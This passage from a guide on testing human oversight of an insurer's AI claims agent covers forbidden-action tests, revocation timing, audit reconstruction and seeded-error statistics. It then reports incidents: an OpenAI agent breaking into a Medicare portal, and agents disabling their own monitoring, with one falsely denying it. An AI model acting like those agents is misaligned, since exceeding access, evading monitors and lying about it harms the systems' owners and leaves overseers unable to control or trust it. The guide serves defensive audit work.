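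To test the claims agent's payment controls, the tester should attempt a forbidden payment by calling the payment tool directly with the agent's credentials. If she only asks the agent to make the payment and it declines, she learns that the model followed its instructions once, but not whether the payment system would have blocked the payment.

Ahn wants systems to detect attempted actions separately from completed ones. Blocked attempts show that a limit works, but if a payment system blocked none last month, its limit may never have been tested. A passed test covers only the actions tried and the system they were tried on, and permissions in a test copy often differ from those in the live system.

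A second test compares the permissions an account holds with those it uses. Suppose the agent's account holds 40 permissions and used 14 of them in the last 90 days. The other 26 are candidates for removal, although the agent may need some of them only after a storm. The comparison can't show that a permission is too broad. An agent that can read every claim but needs only household claims will still use that permission daily.

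The third test measures how long a revocation takes to work. The tester starts a long task, withdraws the agent's authorisation and notes the last action any system accepts. The identity service may show the account as disabled within a second while the claims system accepts the agent's token for another six minutes. If the agent works around the clock, it makes about 43 small payments an hour, so about four would go out in those six minutes. The test should include a payment already in a queue, since stopping the agent may not stop that payment. Ghanem recommends logging these drills and checking that the organisation can halt the system before serious harm occurs.

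### Reconstructing a decision from records alone

To test the audit trail, the tester picks a past decision at random and gives an investigator only the claim number. The investigator has to answer the same seven questions as in D-5208, from what the insurer decided to what happened afterwards, without asking colleagues or opening the customer's current file. The investigator shouldn't be the engineer who built the log, because that engineer could fill gaps from memory.

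The tester should pick payments from the bank statement and refusals from the mailing company's list of letters, then look for the matching records, because a sample drawn from the log cannot include decisions the log missed. If the investigator fully reconstructs all 30 sampled decisions, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that reconstruction would fail on fewer than about 10% of decisions (3 ÷ 30). The sample should include some decisions near the end of the retention period, when records are most likely to be missing.

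Software can also search every record for empty fields, which Ghanem suggests as a way to check that reviewers had the information they needed. This takes little effort, but a completed field can still be wrong. The investigator should therefore compare a few entries with evidence from outside the log, such as the plumber's original report. She can also alter a copy of a record to check that the software detects the broken hash.

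### Seeding errors among real cases

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real cases to test whether reviewers notice it. The insurer can take an old claim that it should have paid, change the names and dates, and put it in the queue as a proposed refusal. The claims system has to identify the case as a test and block any letter or payment. Reviewers should know that the insurer seeds errors, but not which cases contain them.

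Suppose the insurer seeds 50 errors over three months and the reviewers catch 30, a catch rate of 60%. If *c* is the observed catch rate and *n* the number of seeded errors, the 95% interval is approximately

*c* ± 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*) / *n*)

Here that is 60% plus or minus 14 percentage points, or roughly 46% to 74%.

The range is wide enough to affect whether random review is worthwhile. This calculation assumes that reviewers wrongly reverse 1% of correct decisions and that both kinds of error count equally. Reviewers who catch 46% of errors then do more good than harm only if the agent is wrong more than 2.1% of the time. For reviewers who catch 74%, the threshold is 1.3%. The agent's error rate of 2% falls between these thresholds. Narrowing the range to plus or minus 5 percentage points would take about 370 seeded errors.

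The insurer can learn even less about individuals, since each of its ten reviewers saw only five seeded errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors in the long run has almost a one in three chance of catching two or fewer out of five, so about three of ten equally good reviewers would look poor by chance. The insurer should tell reviewers which errors they missed, but it should not discipline anyone on the basis of five cases.

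Seeding all 370 errors in one week would give a more precise estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch, but it would overstate the share they catch in normal operation. Errors would make up about 19% of the refusals in the queue instead of 2%, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Seeding 50 errors over three months adds only about four a week to the 36 real ones, and reviewing the 50 takes five hours in total.

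Seeded errors can also be easier to spot than the agent's own. The insurer can check for this with Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, which also equals the reviewers' miss rate on the system's own errors divided by their miss rate on independently seeded errors. If reviewers miss 40% of the seeded errors but a specialist finds that they missed 60% of the agent's own, the ratio is 1.5 and the seeded test was too easy. The specialist would have to recheck about 1,800 refusals to find 36 of the agent's own errors, so the insurer will probably need several months to collect enough of them.

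The tester should also check the final outcome of each reversal, in case a team leader restores the refusal or the software prepares the letter anyway.

### Reading the override rate

The override rate is much cheaper to measure, because the insurer only has to count changed decisions. But it combines good and bad changes. If *p* is the agent's error rate and *f* the false reversal rate, then

override rate = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*

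Very different situations can therefore produce the same figure, as these invented examples show.

| Agent and reviewers | Agent's error rate | Catch rate | False reversal rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful reviewers | 0.5% | 80% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Average agent, inattentive reviewers | 2% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Poor agent, careful reviewers | 6% | 80% | 0.2% | 5.0% |
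| Average agent, reviewers with poor judgement | 2% | 60% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

Comparing the override rate with the agent's known error rate helps with the second and fourth rows, where the two rates are far apart. But the rates can also be close by coincidence. With a catch rate of 60% and a false reversal rate of 1%, the insurer's reviewers would change 2.2% of refusals, close to the 2% that are wrong. They would have missed 14 of the 36 wrong refusals and reversed about 18 sound ones, but a manager comparing the two rates might conclude that they had found nearly every error. The insurer needs the seeded errors to estimate the catch rate, and a specialist to recheck each reversal to estimate the false reversal rate.

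Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. That is right over a long enough period, but a reviewer who handles 180 refusals a week and catches 60% of errors has about an 11% chance of correcting nothing in a given week, because she may see few wrong refusals. Over four weeks, that chance falls to about one in 6,000.

When reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's, the insurer can also compare their initial disagreement rate with their reversal rate. If they initially disagree with the agent on 6% of refusals but reverse only 1%, either the agent's explanations are persuading them or they don't feel free to overrule it.

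### Who should test, and when

Ghanem wants reviewers and the accountable owner to be separate from the team that builds or operates the models. The insurer's auditor is the obvious choice to run the tests, but the auditor role is read-only, so the access administrator has to create temporary test accounts. The auditor should confirm afterwards that these accounts have been removed. A claims specialist from outside the review team should choose the seeded errors, because a team leader might pick easy ones or warn the staff.

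A reasonable schedule for a company of this size might look like this.

| Test | Routine | Repeat after |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | Every three months | A new role, tool or permission |
| Permissions held and used | Every three months | A change of job, or an agent's retirement |
| Timed revocation | Every six months, sometimes at night | A new payment or identity system |
| Reconstruction | Five decisions a month | A new model, supplier or log format |
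| Seeded errors | About four a week | A new model or review screen, or a large rise in workload |

Ghanem recommends measuring again after every change of model, vendor or fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of data), since a new model may make mistakes that reviewers haven't learned to recognise. The insurer can't wait three months for 50 seeded errors each time, but it could give reviewers a one-morning test with many errors, built from the new model's mistakes. The test will overstate how well reviewers catch errors because errors are so common in it, but the insurer can compare the result with the same kind of test on the old model.

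### Internal audit, certification and inspection

Internal auditors can run all of these tests on live systems as often as they like, so they can establish whether a control worked on particular cases. But they work for the company they are testing, so it helps if they report to the board instead of to the head of household claims, who might not want to disclose a 46% catch rate.

Outside auditors certifying the insurer against ISO/IEC 42001 can confirm that it has a procedure for testing its reviewers and follows it. A company whose reviewers caught only 20% of seeded errors could still pass if it recorded the result and planned a response.

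A regulator can establish whether a company broke the law, and can often compel it to hand over private documents. But inspections are infrequent and often follow a complaint or incident. In August, after an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face, US State Attorneys General (2026) wrote that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws and asked it to preserve all relevant records. Such a request can prevent logs from being deleted, but it can't recover anything the company never recorded.

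Inspections vary in quality. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the timeline, partly from documents released in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the portal, which the government agency Services Australia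 runs.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It wrote that the model had run instructions on the server without an account or password, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

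In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said the delay occurred because it wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account. OpenAI accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Better access limits on either side could have prevented the breach. OpenAI could have given the agent saved copies of public web pages instead of a live connection. Services Australia's server should not have run commands from a public form. A tester attempting forbidden actions might well have found that flaw first.

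OpenAI's records were good enough to reconstruct the breach, but for up to 54 days nobody noticed what they contained. An alert after the agent's failed attempt at the first agency could have revealed the problem that day, and a person watching the run could have limited it. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that staff can now stop training immediately if a model uses the internet in an unintended way. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

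Services Australia also lost time. The email went to an inbox that its staff checked once a day, and news of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An organisation can test for such delays by sending a mock report to its security inbox on a Friday evening and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can act.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents doing routine coding work weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor.

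OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. It is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The company did not consider the incidents its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

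Separation of duties would have prevented both cases, whatever the agents' reasons. If an agent's account can't change its own monitoring, a misread instruction does no damage. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services similarly recommends setting security limits outside the agent because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules". Where an agent needs to edit monitoring code, requiring a person to approve the change before it takes effect would limit the harm.

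The false denial also shows why investigators shouldn't rely on an agent's account of its own actions. An independent record of every change to the code and settings would reveal the removal. A disabled monitor looks much like one that has detected nothing, so the insurer can also have its software send a harmless test event through every monitor each hour. Staff can then treat a missing event as an alarm.

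### How many organisations run such tests

There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for how many organisations test these controls. Official and academic studies mostly measure whether organisations publish documents. Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* describes how researchers checked 224 Australian government agencies six months after the deadline for most federal agencies to publish a statement on their use of AI. Only 29 had one that was easy to find, and a deeper search raised the total to 101, or about 45%.

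New York's hiring law comes closer, since it requires an actual test. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found published bias audits from only 18. Employers have wide discretion over whether the law applies to them, so the others weren't necessarily breaking it. A bias audit examines a tool's results but doesn't show whether anyone could overrule them.

Markovic cites a survey of European businesses in which 24% had a documented approach to responsible AI and 10% had a data governance strategy. Amazon Web Services, which sells AI services, commissioned the survey. The share of businesses that seed errors or rehearse reconstructions is probably well below 24%, though some companies without an AI policy will test access limits as part of ordinary security work. A more useful survey would ask companies when they last seeded errors and what share of those errors their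 reviewers caught.
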